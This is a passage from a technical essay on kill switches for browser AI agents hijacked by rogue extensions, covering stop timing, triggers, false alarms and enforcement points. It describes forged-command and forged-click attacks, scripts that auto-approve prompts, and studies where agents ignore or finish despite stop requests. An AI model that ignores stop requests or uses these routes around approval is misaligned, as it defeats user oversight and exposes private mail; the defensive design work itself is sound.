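Let F be the time from the first illegitimate command to the first release of private data, and L the time from that command to the stop. If L is shorter than F, the agent reads no private data. If L is longer, the agent makes its first read at F and continues at regular intervals until it is stopped. If an agent first reads at 12 seconds and then every 6 seconds, a 10-second stop prevents every read, a 13-second stop allows one and a 60-second stop allows nine.

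F depends on the attack and on what is already open. An agent that uses a model typically needs one step to open the mail site and another to read the mail. At 5 to 15 seconds per step, F is about 10 to 30 seconds. If the mail is already open in a tab that the agent can use, one step may be enough. With direct commands and a message already on the screen, F can be under 50 milliseconds.

Airlock's times give a rough idea of what an automatic stop could achieve. Its slowest detection took about 0.65 seconds and its slow commands about 2.3 seconds, for a total of about 3 seconds. A browser with similar delays could stop an agent before a 5-second model step produced its first read, if the detector recognised the command as soon as it arrived and the stop took effect mid-step. The same system would be too slow to stop an attack that uses direct commands, because even its fastest median detection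 time, 136 milliseconds, is longer than the whole attack takes.

Better delivery of the stop can't prevent the first read, which happens before anyone sends a stop. Only a gate can prevent it, because a gate makes the read wait for a check, however fast the attacker is. The wait can be short, as a later section shows.

Zhan and colleagues observed the race in a smart-home test, where an assistant was about to read a schedule with a false entry. After an early alert, a control that simply blocked the schedule at its source acted before the assistant's first read in all five runs. Two controls that were more selective each acted in time in only one run of five. With each of them, the assistant answered an average of 9 out of 45 questions correctly, which is what one perfect run and four complete failures would give. That average describes none of the runs, and the average for a kill switch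 whose latency is close to F can mislead in the same way.

One of these controls relies on a stop command only if the command is expected to arrive more than 50 milliseconds before the harm. When Zhan and colleagues switched this rule off and added a 4-second delay, a harmful action got through in one run in 12. Their usual estimate of the delivery delay was 400 milliseconds, but some commands took 2.3 seconds. A local gateway also checked each action again just before it happened, so the system did not depend on that estimate alone. A browser agent needs both the timing rule and the local check because a stop command can take longer than expected to arrive.

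Attacks that rely on the agent to email the data out, as LayerX's did, have a second deadline, when the email is sent. If each step takes 6 seconds and the agent needs one step for the inbox, five for the messages and one to send the email, the email goes out after 42 seconds. A stop that is complete after 30 seconds is too late to prevent the first read but still prevents the email. A time budget should therefore specify whether the stop has to be complete before the first read or before the first delivery to the attacker.

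### A person at the button

People cannot react within 50 milliseconds. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) timed how quickly 1,469 adults pressed a button after a target appeared on a screen. The average was 231 milliseconds, or 213 without equipment delays. The corrected average for the youngest group, aged 18 to 24, was still 200 milliseconds. The researchers treated any response faster than 110 milliseconds as a false alarm, assuming the person had pressed before seeing the target.

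At 20 reads per second, an attacker's code makes four reads in 213 milliseconds. The people in the experiment had a finger on the button, knew that a target would appear within a couple of seconds, and had nothing to decide. A browser user instead has to notice something odd while doing other work, understand that the agent is acting for someone else, and find the control. Khan assumes that a person asked to approve an agent's action will take seconds to minutes.

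Suppose an agent makes its first read after 6 seconds, and software detects the problem and asks the user whether to stop it. Airlock's slow cases took 0.65 seconds for detection and 2.3 seconds for delivery, which would leave about 3 seconds for the user's decision and for draining. A user who is already watching the agent might respond in time, but one reading an unexpected warning probably would not. The warning itself may also come late, as Claude's red banner did.

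The button is still useful because it limits later reads. A user who stops the 3-second agent after one minute instead of 15 keeps it from reading another 280 pages. To protect the first page, though, the software has to suspend reading automatically, then ask the user whether to resume. OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems in its internal systems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Automatic stops will interrupt some legitimate work, so their value depends on how often the detector is wrong, which the next section covers.

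### A precedent from machine guarding

Factory engineers have a standard method for a similar problem. A light curtain is a row of beams in front of a dangerous machine, and a hand that breaks a beam triggers a stop. The machine needs time to halt, so the curtain has to stand far enough away that the hand cannot reach the moving parts first. The international standard for this calculation is ISO 13855, published as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula:

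**S = (K × T) + DDS + Z**

S is the required distance, K is the speed of the approaching person, and T is the time from the sensor's response until the danger has ended. DDS is the distance a body part can travel past the safeguard before the safeguard responds, and Z covers supplemental distances. The standard uses a speed of 2,000 millimetres per second for arms and hands and 1,600 for walking. If the distance calculated for arms and hands at 2,000 exceeds 500 millimetres, the standard permits using 1,600 instead, as long as the final distance is at least 500 millimetres.

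If a machine takes half a second to stop, the higher speed gives a distance of 1,000 millimetres, so the engineer may recalculate with the lower speed. That gives 800 millimetres before adding DDS and Z. If worn brakes raise the stopping time to 0.7 seconds, the distance at the lower speed grows to 1,120 millimetres and the curtain has to move back.

Without the additions, the rule requires that the hand take at least as long to reach the danger as the machine takes to stop. For a browser agent, this means F must be longer than L. T covers decision, delivery and draining, but it starts only when the sensor responds. DDS allows for the hand's movement before that, and a designer similarly has to allow for reads that happen before detection.

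The standard requires a design change if the required distance does not fit the available space. The browser equivalent of moving the curtain back is lengthening F, for example by making the agent wait a few seconds before its first read of a mail site. If users will not accept the wait, the designer needs a gate. Machine builders can similarly use guard locking, which keeps a door shut until the danger has passed.

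The standard also requires an engineer who measures T to use the highest of ten results, not the average, according to Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855*. Ten measurements would be too few for a system with delays like Airlock's, since ten commands have only about a 10% chance of including one of the slowest 1%. A browser test needs many more runs, some of them under heavy load.

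The comparison does not hold for speed, because agents get faster from one year to the next, while the human approach speeds that ISO describes as proven in practical experience do not. Code that bypasses the model is faster still. A kill-switch budget should therefore state the read rate it assumes, and its owner should recalculate it whenever the model or the browser connection changes.

### What "stops in milliseconds" leaves out

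A vendor can truthfully advertise a stop in milliseconds while reads of private data continue for a minute. Suppose detection takes 30 seconds, the user's decision 20 seconds, delivery 20 milliseconds and draining 10 seconds. The total delay, L, is then 60.02 seconds. At 20 reads per second, code that bypasses the model makes about 1,200 reads in that time, and the advertised 20 milliseconds accounts for less than one of them.

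Product descriptions often omit when the timing starts and stops. In *The Agentic Kill Switch*, written for the security company Straiker, Shah (2026) writes that the company's product lets security teams take agents offline "in seconds". People operate the control, so a buyer should ask whether those seconds include the time they need to notice the problem and decide to act. The Chrome Web Store listing for *AI Browser Guard* describes a one-click emergency switch that sends stop commands to all tabs. To show that these commands end the reading, the developer would have to measure when the last tab released its last data.

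These questions turn a speed claim into something a buyer can compare with a time budget:

- Does the measurement start at the first bad command, at the alert or at the click on the stop button?
- Does it end when the system sends the stop, when a component receives it, or when the last private data has left the page or the computer?
- Who or what made the decision in the test, and does the figure include that time?
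- How many reads were under way when the stop arrived, and what happened to their results?
- Is the figure an average, a high percentile or the worst case, and how many runs and how much load does it cover?
- Did the test use an agent working through a model, direct browser commands or both, and at what read rate?
- How long did the first read take in the same test, and in how many runs did the stop come before it?

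## Choosing what triggers the stop

A trigger is the event or signal that sets off the stop. Some triggers can fire before the agent has read anything, when there is little evidence of an attack. Others fire only after the agent has opened several messages, when the evidence is better but some of the data has already been exposed.

### When an extension gains access

A rogue extension needs access to the agent's control page before it can send the agent commands. The browser or an employer's management software can raise an alarm when an extension gains that access, possibly days before the first forged command.

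Harmless software will set off most of these alarms, because ad blockers, password managers and translation tools often ask to run on every website. The alarm also misses attacks through an extension that already has this access, since a criminal who buys the extension or hijacks its updates needs no new permission. A mild response therefore makes sense, such as turning off autonomous mode until the user or an administrator has reviewed the extension.

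### Checking who sent the command

The agent's software can check the sender when a command arrives, before the agent opens a page. Refusing a forged command prevents even the first read, and the refusal can also serve as an alarm. Anthropic restricted outside callers to nine tasks, but as Malwarebytes notes, this didn't limit who could make a request.

The simplest sender check uses isTrusted, the browser's label for real clicks. Manifold proposes adding one line that rejects clicks without that label. This check would have blocked the forged Gmail task but not ClaudeBleed, which involved no click.

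The label has gaps because, according to JetBrains' *isTrusted*, it also covers some events that a script causes the browser to generate. In *Exploring Event.isTrusted in JavaScript*, Nadel triggered events on a form from a script, and the browser marked only the click as untrusted. It marked the focus and submit events as trusted, so a handler that listened for the submit event would accept a forged request.

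Chrome's debugger interface can also produce trusted events, as Daniel (2023) pointed out in *Add support for emitting isTrusted=true events from the chrome extension content script*, on a Chromium mailing list. An extension with the debugger permission could use this to fake a click that passes the check. An extension that can change the page might instead place the agent's button under something the user is about to click. The click would then be real, but the user would not have meant to start the task.

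The Hacker News reported that Manifold also wants the side panel to start in the mode that asks for approval every time, instead of taking its mode from the panel's address. This would keep the approval box in place if another flaw let an attacker change the address, but it would not detect a forged command.

One of the three remedies LayerX proposed is to accept outside messages only from extensions whose identifiers are on a list, rather than from every script on a trusted site. This would have blocked ClaudeBleed's messages, though Anthropic would have had to replace any legitimate feature that used the same channel. It would not have blocked the forged click, which made Anthropic's own content script send the message.

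Another remedy is to have the page sign each request, so that the agent's extension can verify where it came from. If each signature works only once, an attacker can't record a valid request and send it again. But if code on the page can sign requests, a rogue script on that page may be able to use the same code. Keeping the signing key on the vendor's server doesn't help if the server signs requests for anyone with a logged-in session.

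Weizman argues in *ThisBash Escape* that a signed-in web session is not in itself evidence that the user authorised a command. A signature is better evidence if the software creates it only after a real click somewhere other extensions cannot reach, such as the agent's side panel or the browser's own interface.

LayerX's third remedy ties each approval to one action and lets it work only once. An approval to read the five latest emails would not cover sending a summary of them. The remedy would have defeated the repeated "Yes, proceed" messages in ClaudeBleed, but it would not have protected users in autonomous mode, where there is no approval to forge.

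Where the approval appears also matters. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes a test of Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks to Claude's desktop app from another device. Claude asked for approval before acting, but the buttons appeared on a claude.ai page that the researchers' extension controlled. Their script clicked any "Allow" button every second. Tying each approval to one action would not have helped, because the script approved exactly what Claude had proposed. Code on that page could not reliably check for real clicks, because the extension could interfere with it.

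| Remedy | ClaudeBleed's forged messages | Manifold's forged click | Code inside the Gemini panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject script-generated clicks | Not caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Always start in the mode that asks | Not caught | Not caught, but approval still required | Not caught |
| Accept only listed extensions | Caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Sign each request | Caught if page scripts cannot sign | Not caught if Anthropic's content script signs | Not caught if the panel's code can sign |
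| One-time approval for one action | Repeated approvals caught, except in autonomous mode | Not caught if the user approves the task | Not caught |

As the last column shows, sender checks can't stop an attacker whose code is already running inside the trusted panel, because its commands come from the sender the check trusts. The browser has to either keep extensions from altering the panel or check the reads themselves.

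### Checking the action against the request

Anthropic released Claude in Chrome to all paying customers on 26 August 2026 with a new check on the agent's actions, according to the Japanese technology site @IT. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the check as a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe. Before Claude acts, the classifier compares actions such as opening a new website or typing into a page with the user's original request, and blocks those that don't match. Because the check runs before the action, it could in principle prevent the first read.

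Anthropic combined the classifier with probes, which scan web content for hidden instructions before Claude acts on it. It tested these defences with attacks that professional security testers wrote. @IT reports that the test covered 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each for every configuration. Anthropic's success rates for the unprotected models exclude attacks that never reached the model because Claude did not open the page containing them.

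Without added safeguards, the attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. The probes available in November 2025 lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 16.7%. With the current probes and the classifier, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged that all of them involved low-severity scenarios. The published figures don't separate the classifier's contribution from that of the newer probes.

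Even with zero successes, the true success rate could be as high as 0.23% at 95% confidence, assuming all 1,290 attempts reached the model and were independent. But ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent, and counting each scenario only once raises that limit to about 2.3%. The testers also developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, so an attacker who tailored them to a newer model might do better.

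The larger problem for a kill switch is that Anthropic's tests used instructions hidden in web content. In those attacks, the user makes a genuine request and the attacker tries to divert Claude from it, so comparing Claude's actions with the request can expose the attack. A rogue extension forges the request. If the forged request is to summarise the user's mail, opening the mailbox and reading messages match it. Clubic presented the new check as Anthropic's response to the July findings, but a forged click that supplies the request would pass this comparison.

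The check's design makes this failure likely. Claude in Chrome uses the same mechanism as auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier in auto mode receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, to keep hostile web pages and the agent's own arguments from influencing it. The browser version can also use the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, but a screenshot of the inbox would not show who had asked Claude to open it.

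Anthropic's engineers faced a similar problem in Claude Code. When the main agent delegates work to a second agent, the second agent receives the instructions as if they were a user's message, so the work looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs a classifier when the main agent delegates the work, while the classifier can still identify the instructions as coming from an agent. The equivalent for a rogue extension is to check the sender when the request arrives.

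The classifier can still help if some of its rules apply to every request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A browser agent could require approval in a protected panel before it sends mail content to an address the user has never written to. That would have interrupted LayerX's attack before the agent sent the summary, but after it had read the five emails.

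Buyers should ask whether such a classifier also reviews reads. Claude Code lets file reads skip the classifier because they do not change anything. This makes sense when the main danger is deleted code, but reading a mailbox can itself be harmful. Anthropic says that the automatic setting in Claude in Chrome reviews every action, while Clubic describes a check before sensitive actions such as submitting a form, sending a message or downloading a file.

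The classifier also makes mistakes when the request is genuine. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Code, it missed 17% of 52 real cases of the agent exceeding what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A forged request gives it the same kind of false consent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found a considerably higher miss rate on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear, partly because some file edits bypassed the classifier.

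### Watching what the agent does

Unusual behaviour can reveal an attack that has passed both checks. Security staff cannot rely on their usual alarms because there is no suspicious login to detect, as Borah (2026), who works for the security company Akto, writes in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*. Borah recommends recording every prompt, tool call and result, because without a record of normal behaviour for comparison, a hijacked agent can look healthy. The agent should not be able to edit that record, since an attacker can tell it to delete the evidence.

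One useful signal is a mail read with no recent user gesture, such as a click or key press. Browsers already distinguish real gestures from simulated ones for some extension features. Extension.js' *Trigger actions and commands* notes that features that depend on the activeTab permission behave differently after its testing tool replays a click on a toolbar button than after a real click. A browser agent could require a real gesture in its own panel shortly before a task's first mail read. This signal can fire before any data leaves the page.

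Accepting a gesture anywhere in the browser would make the signal much weaker. People click often while they work, so a rogue extension could wait for the next click. Nobody clicks when a scheduled task starts, so the software can instead check a protected record made when the user set up the task.

An unusual read rate can reveal code that bypasses the model. Suppose the alarm goes off at more than 10 reads in 10 seconds. Code that makes 20 reads per second sets it off on the 11th read, half a second after the first. An agent that reads every 6 seconds never sets it off, because it makes at most two reads in any 10 seconds. A forged request for five emails produces the same read rate as a genuine one, so this alarm can't tell them apart.

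A decoy message is an email that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, perhaps an old one with a subject line about passwords. Suppose a mailbox holds 1,000 messages, including 5 decoys. An attacker who reads 20 messages at random has about a 10% chance of opening a decoy, and one who reads 300 has about an 83% chance. Decoys therefore work better against bulk copying than against the theft of a few recent emails. An attacker who searches for passwords would open a decoy sooner, but so would an agent searching old mail for a user's lost password.

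### The person as a trigger

Unlike any detector, the user knows whether they made the request, but they can use that knowledge only if they notice the agent working. Anthropic advises users to stop a task immediately if Claude discusses unrelated topics, opens unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information. A forged request for a mail summary might not cause any noticeable behavior of this kind, especially if the user often asks for mail summaries.

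Some warnings, like Claude's red banner, appear only once the session is running, and users may not answer even a timely question carefully. Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, a research company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

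Anthropic used these results to argue for its own classifier, and the testers, who were not working on their own projects, might have been more careful with their own mail. Still, the company's usage data also suggest that people approve prompts out of habit. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They probably reject some plans because of their quality, but people do seem to think more about a few substantial questions than about a stream of small ones.

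If a request looks forged, the software should ask the user whether they made it, for example, "Did you ask Claude to summarise your mail just now?" The usual "Allow" or "Deny" prompt makes the user judge whether reading mail is dangerous, which it usually isn't. The question should appear in the browser's own interface or somewhere else an extension can't alter, and it should show the exact request and its source.

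### Why most alarms will be false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. If 10 out of one million agent sessions contain an attack, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary sessions would catch 9 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

| | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With an attack | 10 | 9 |
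| Without an attack | 999,990 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,009 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms comes from a real attack. If every alarm ended the session, the kill switch would interrupt about 111 innocent users for each attack it stopped, and one attack would still get through. Half the alarms would be real only if the detector wrongly flagged about one ordinary session in 111,000.

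A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per session may be optimistic. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier in Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If a session has 25 ordinary actions and the errors are independent, nearly 10% of ordinary sessions contain at least one false alarm. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, included a blocked action. Some of those blocks were no doubt correct, but most users would soon stop using a kill switch that ended every such session.

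### Hold first, kill on stronger evidence

The alternative is a graded response. A weak signal pauses the agent's reads and outgoing messages. Stronger evidence triggers a full kill, which ends the task, discards the text the agent has collected and blocks further commands.

If each of the 1,000 false alarms holds an agent for 10 seconds, users lose less than three hours in total, compared with about 167 hours if each one ends a task that takes 10 minutes to repeat. Because a hold wastes so little time, the designer can trigger it on weaker evidence, early enough to protect the first read.

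A second check can then determine which held sessions to kill. Suppose it confirms 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. It would kill about 18 of the 1,009 held sessions, and about 8 of those would contain attacks. Nearly half the kills would be correct, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 if every held session were killed. The second check would also release about one real attack, so the software should keep monitoring sessions after they resume.

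This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. Two AI models that read the same forged request are likely to make the same mistake, whereas a model and a check for real gestures use different evidence. Claude Code's classifier, for example, uses the same record for both of its checks. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but the share of real cases that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

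Anthropic's products already use a form of graded response. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it returns to asking the user for approval, or ends the process if it is running without a user interface. Anthropic describes a similar return to step-by-step approval in Claude in Chrome. Counting blocks suits an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions, but a forged mail task may never cause a block, so a kill switch for rogue extensions must also respond to other signals.

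| Signal | First response | Evidence for a full kill |
|---|---|---|
| Extension gains access to the control page | Turn off autonomous mode | A forged command follows |
| Forged click or invalid signature | Refuse the command and hold reads | The same sender has already started a task |
| Action does not match the request | Block the action | Repeated attempts, or an attempt to send mail to a stranger |
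| Mail read with no recent gesture | Hold the read and ask the user | The user denies making the request or does not answer |
| Decoy message opened | Hold reads and ask the user | The user denies making the request, or a second signal appears |
| Page reads too fast for the agent's model | Full kill | Already sufficient |
| User presses stop | Full kill | Already sufficient |

A hold needs a time limit, and the task should end if nobody answers in time. If the agent resumed automatically instead, an attacker could get the data by acting while the user was away. Attackers might also set off alarms on purpose to disrupt the agent, a problem that a later section covers.

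## Choosing where the stop is enforced

When a trigger fires, some code has to refuse the agent's next read. The place where this happens is the enforcement point. A designer can choose from six, listed here from the model outward: the text the model reads, the program loop that carries out the model's tool calls, the agent's extension, the browser, the network path, and the provider's servers.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can halt a running AI agent, from the model down to the power supply, and describes how each can fail. If the provider stops the model, instructions it has already issued may still run. If a company cuts the agent off from one tool, the agent's program may retry or find another route. Different organisations control different places, so the person who notices an attack may not have access to the one needed to stop it.

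### Text that asks the model to stop

An in-band stop is text that works only if the model reads and follows it. It is the easiest kind of stop to build, because anyone who can put text where the model will read it can send one.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures how often such text halts web agents given harmful tasks. Its 550 prompts cover eight kinds of task, such as collecting people's contact details from a website or scanning it for security holes. The researchers disguised the requests with ten known jailbreak patterns. They placed the stop text on the second page of every run, where any agent that had not already refused the task would see it, so the results measure only whether agents obey the text once they see it.

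The researchers tried four stop texts: a handwritten command, a legal notice citing computer-crime laws, a string of characters optimised to make a small open model refuse, and AutoGuard, a hidden passage that an algorithm selected from 100 candidates. They tested Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, each as a text-only agent, as an agent that also works from images, and as an agent whose operator had told it to ignore stop notices. They also tested a version of Qwen 3.5 without its safety training, for a total of thirteen combinations of model and setup.

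| Stop text | Average share of runs stopped | Lowest and highest combination | Ordinary tasks GPT-5.2 still completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 1.3% to 98.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.4% to 97.9% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 0.2% to 73.5% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 0% to 11.0% | 48.4% |
| None | – | – | 78.7% |

A run counts as stopped if the agent quit as soon as it read the text, before doing anything harmful. The percentages exclude runs in which the agent refused before seeing the text.

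Results varied widely by model. As text-only agents, GPT-5.2 obeyed the handwritten command in 97% of runs and Gemma 4 in 20%. When the operator had told the agent to ignore stop notices, the average fell from 62.9% to 7.7% for the handwritten command and from 56.8% to 16.4% for AutoGuard. Each figure comes from a single pass through the prompts, and the researchers did not check whether the harmful tasks would have succeeded.

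All four texts also disrupted legitimate work, which makes them unsuitable as permanent notices on a website. The disruption matters less for an emergency stop, because the software would add the text only after an alarm.

### Stop requests at login and in mid-task

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested agents by giving them harmless jobs on a server. The agents connected over SSH, a standard way to run commands on a remote computer, and at login they saw a request for automated agents to withdraw. The request can't block an agent that ignores it, and in this it is like robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away.

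The task was to check free disk space. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 attempts, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Llama 3.3 rarely detected the message. In a smaller test, Munirathinam told GPT-4o that the server's owner had authorised the check, and it went ahead in four of five attempts.

Agents that had already started work were harder to stop. In this test, the stop request arrived after the first or second command of a server health check. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 attempts, and ran about 2.5 more commands on average. Neither model mentioned the request when it came at the end of a command's output. When it came as a message in the conversation, they mentioned it every time but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 attempts when the request came in command output.

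### How far this applies to a hijacked assistant

A hijacked assistant falls somewhere between the agents in these two studies. Its model has normal safety training, and the forged request looks like an ordinary task from its user, much as in Munirathinam's tests. The tasks in KILLBENCH's main prompts were plainly harmful once the disguise was removed. AutoGuard works partly by leading the model to conclude that its task is illegitimate, but a request to summarise five emails gives the model little reason to conclude that.

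The ordinary tasks in KILLBENCH are a closer match. The handwritten command cut GPT-5.2's completion rate on them from 79% to under 1%, so firm wording can disrupt an innocent-looking job. But KILLBENCH measured task completion, and an agent that fails to finish may still have read several pages. The 2.5 extra commands from Munirathinam's agents would be enough to open half of the five emails. Those agents worked on a server, though, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models in a browser may respond better or worse.

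A rogue extension can also interfere with the stop text. In ClaudeBleed the extension wrote the prompt, so it could have added an instruction to ignore stop notices. KILLBENCH's agents received that instruction from their operator, whose instructions usually outrank a user's, so it might have less effect in a forged user request. An extension with a script on the mail page could also delete the notice before the agent read it, as LayerX deleted the word "private" from a Drive page.

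Even an obedient agent would stop too late if the notice were on the mail page, because it would get the notice and the mail in the same read. Designers can still send an in-band stop, since it takes little effort and the agent may respond by reporting what it has done so far, but they should set the time budget as if the stop had no effect.

### Every read must pass the check

A stop that works without the model's cooperation must be enforced where code can refuse a read. An old computer security test for such a place is complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) credits the rule to Saltzer and Schroeder and distinguishes it from the ability to intervene at any stage of an agent's work. A product with that ability may still let a bad read through, because being able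 to intervene does not require it to block what it detects.

To apply the test, a designer lists every way private text can leave a page and checks that each one passes through the proposed enforcement point. For the agents described so far, the list includes the page-text tool, screenshots, the tool for finding elements on a page, mail fetched through an API, and commands from a built-in panel. Missing even one of these paths is enough to defeat the stop. Similarly, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a sandbox no longer gives complete protection if the agent can reach a helper tool outside it or communicate over an unfiltered channel.

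The check also has to come before the read. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor on the agent's host computer that handles everything going into and out of the agent. If the agent sends a message and needs only a confirmation, the monitor can hold the message and return a stand-in reply while it decides whether to send it. When the agent requests content, it needs the real result, so the monitor must decide before the request goes out. In LayerX's attack, such a monitor could have held the final email while the agent carried on, but holding a mail read would have halted the whole task.

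### The program loop and the agent's extension

The program loop sends the model's tool calls to the browser and returns the results. Munirathinam added an interceptor that scanned each tool result for the stop line and ended the loop when it found one. It stopped all 120 runs across six models and made no false stops in 60 runs without a stop line. Without the interceptor, the models stopped in 28 of 120 runs on the same task. The tools were simulated, and the perfect score follows from the design, since no more tool calls can be made once the loop has ended.

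For private data, that interceptor would act one read too late, because it detects the stop line only in a result that has already come back. A kill switch should check a stop flag before each tool call and again before the result goes to the model. In Khan's tests, enforcing a stop where the agent calls its tools, outside the framework's own control flow, closed every gap for actions that passed through that point.

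The agent loop may not run on the user's computer. Many Claude in Chrome sessions run in Anthropic's cloud and send their tool calls to the extension, so a stop flag in the loop takes effect only after a message crosses the internet. The extension can block the calls locally, even if the cloud loop keeps sending them.

The agent's extension is a strong place to enforce the stop because every tool call that reaches a page through it must run its code, whether the call comes from the side panel, the cloud or a desktop app. Unit 42 explains that Chrome's design prevents one extension from interfering with another or giving it commands. A rogue extension can still trick the agent's extension with forged messages and clicks, but it cannot rewrite a stop flag in the agent's background script.

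The flag should apply to the whole extension. LayerX got around one of Anthropic's fixes by opening a second session, and a flag covering only one session would not have stopped reads in the other. The flag also needs to be in permanent storage, because Chrome shuts down idle background scripts, which erases anything they held only in memory. The check belongs in the code that every tool uses to take text or images from a page, so that it also covers tools like the one for finding elements.

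Gates in the agent's software can be very strict. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, built one that checks each click, navigation and typed entry, and hides private text from the model behind placeholders until the model requests it. The gate blocked all 56 attacks in a test on a network of 28 websites, even when the researchers let the attacker dictate the model's output after any contact with untrusted content. Agents using five different models still completed 67% to 86% of ordinary tasks.

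However, SPIDES would not detect a forged request. Zverev and colleagues designed it to defend against hostile web content, and it trusts the user, the browser and the agent's software, so it would treat a rogue extension's request for a mail summary as the user's own. A kill switch could still use the placeholders. After a stop, the software would refuse to reveal the text behind any more of them, which would protect text still hidden on pages the agent had already opened.

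### Commands that never reach the model

In the Chrome flaw that Unit 42 found, code injected into the Gemini panel sent its commands directly to the browser, so stopping the model, its program loop or Google's servers would not have blocked them. The injected code could have kept taking screenshots after the user saw a message that the assistant had stopped.

Only the browser can refuse these commands. Its main process runs separately from web pages and carries out privileged operations, such as reading a local file or capturing a tab. A gate there can block commands from both the agent and the injected code, because both depend on these operations.

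Chrome already has part of this mechanism, a gate that limits which origins the agent may read. According to Google, the limit also applies to frames from other sites embedded in an allowed page, and the agent cannot add an origin to the permitted set without the gate's approval. An emergency stop could empty the set and refuse all additions. It would also have to cover the panel's other functions, because limiting which websites the agent can read does not block access to local files.

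Restricting which sites an agent can contact does not remove the need for a stop. Trail of Bits proposes that an agent with content from one site in its conversation should be able to send requests only to that site, and that an agent with content from several sites should be able to send none. This rule would block many leaks between websites, but a forged mail task could comply with it because the agent can both read the messages and send the summary in Gmail.

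Extensions reach the browser's automation interface through the debugger permission. A stop enforced there is narrower, because closing the interface can leave page text readable, as in Claude's extension.

Enforcing the stop in the main process also leaves a gap, because a content script already in a page can read the page's text without going through the main process each time. The browser therefore cannot approve each read separately, but it can refuse to inject new scripts, cut the existing script's connection to its extension, or disable the extension and reload the page. A gate on the agent doesn't stop rogue extensions from copying Gmail content with their own scripts, as those in the AiFrame campaign did.

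### The network path

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of intercepting an agent's web requests. A block in the operating system or on the network is authoritative, but so coarse that it may disrupt unrelated traffic. A change to the browser's code gives the strongest guarantee, but someone has to maintain a modified browser or persuade the vendor to adopt the change. An extension is easy to install, but its guarantee holds only if no other extension is influencing the same requests.

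The researchers chose an extension, which matches each request to a list of actions that the website publishes, such as viewing a cart or placing an order, and blocks actions the user's task does not need. In a test on GitLab, a code-hosting site, it blocked all 12 attacks, with scripts standing in for a fully hijacked agent. A sequence of 11 page visits took 7% to 15% longer than usual. The system does not yet cover WebSockets, the long-lived connections that many sites use for live updates.

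It also assumes that no malicious extension in the browser interferes with web requests, but a kill switch for rogue extensions has to work when one does. Meng and colleagues remark that in that case "the user has bigger problems than prompt injection attackers".

A network block, wherever it is placed, doesn't stop the agent from reading text the browser has already downloaded. The agent can read an open message without any new web request, and a webmail page may have downloaded other messages in advance. The user's and the agent's requests also carry the same cookie, so blocking the mail site locks out both. A company could instead block the agent provider's address to keep new page text from reaching the provider, but firewalls often apply a new rule only to new connections, and the agent may already have one open.

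### The provider's servers

Providers can also stop agents from their own side. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four measures: limiting the rate of requests, suspending a customer or workspace, withdrawing a model version and, in a catastrophe, shutting down the platform. It found that four vendors offered these measures only in part. A rate limit lowers r, the number of reads per second, but the agent keeps reading. A suspension can end a loop that runs in the cloud, while a local loop stops receiving instructions from the model. Any tool calls the model has already issued may still run.

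The provider has much more control over a remote agent such as ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, because it runs the browser as well as the model. It can refuse reads in that browser's main process, which an extension on the user's computer can't reach. But the extension might forge commands on the web page where the user controls the agent, so the provider still has to check where commands come from.

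### The points compared

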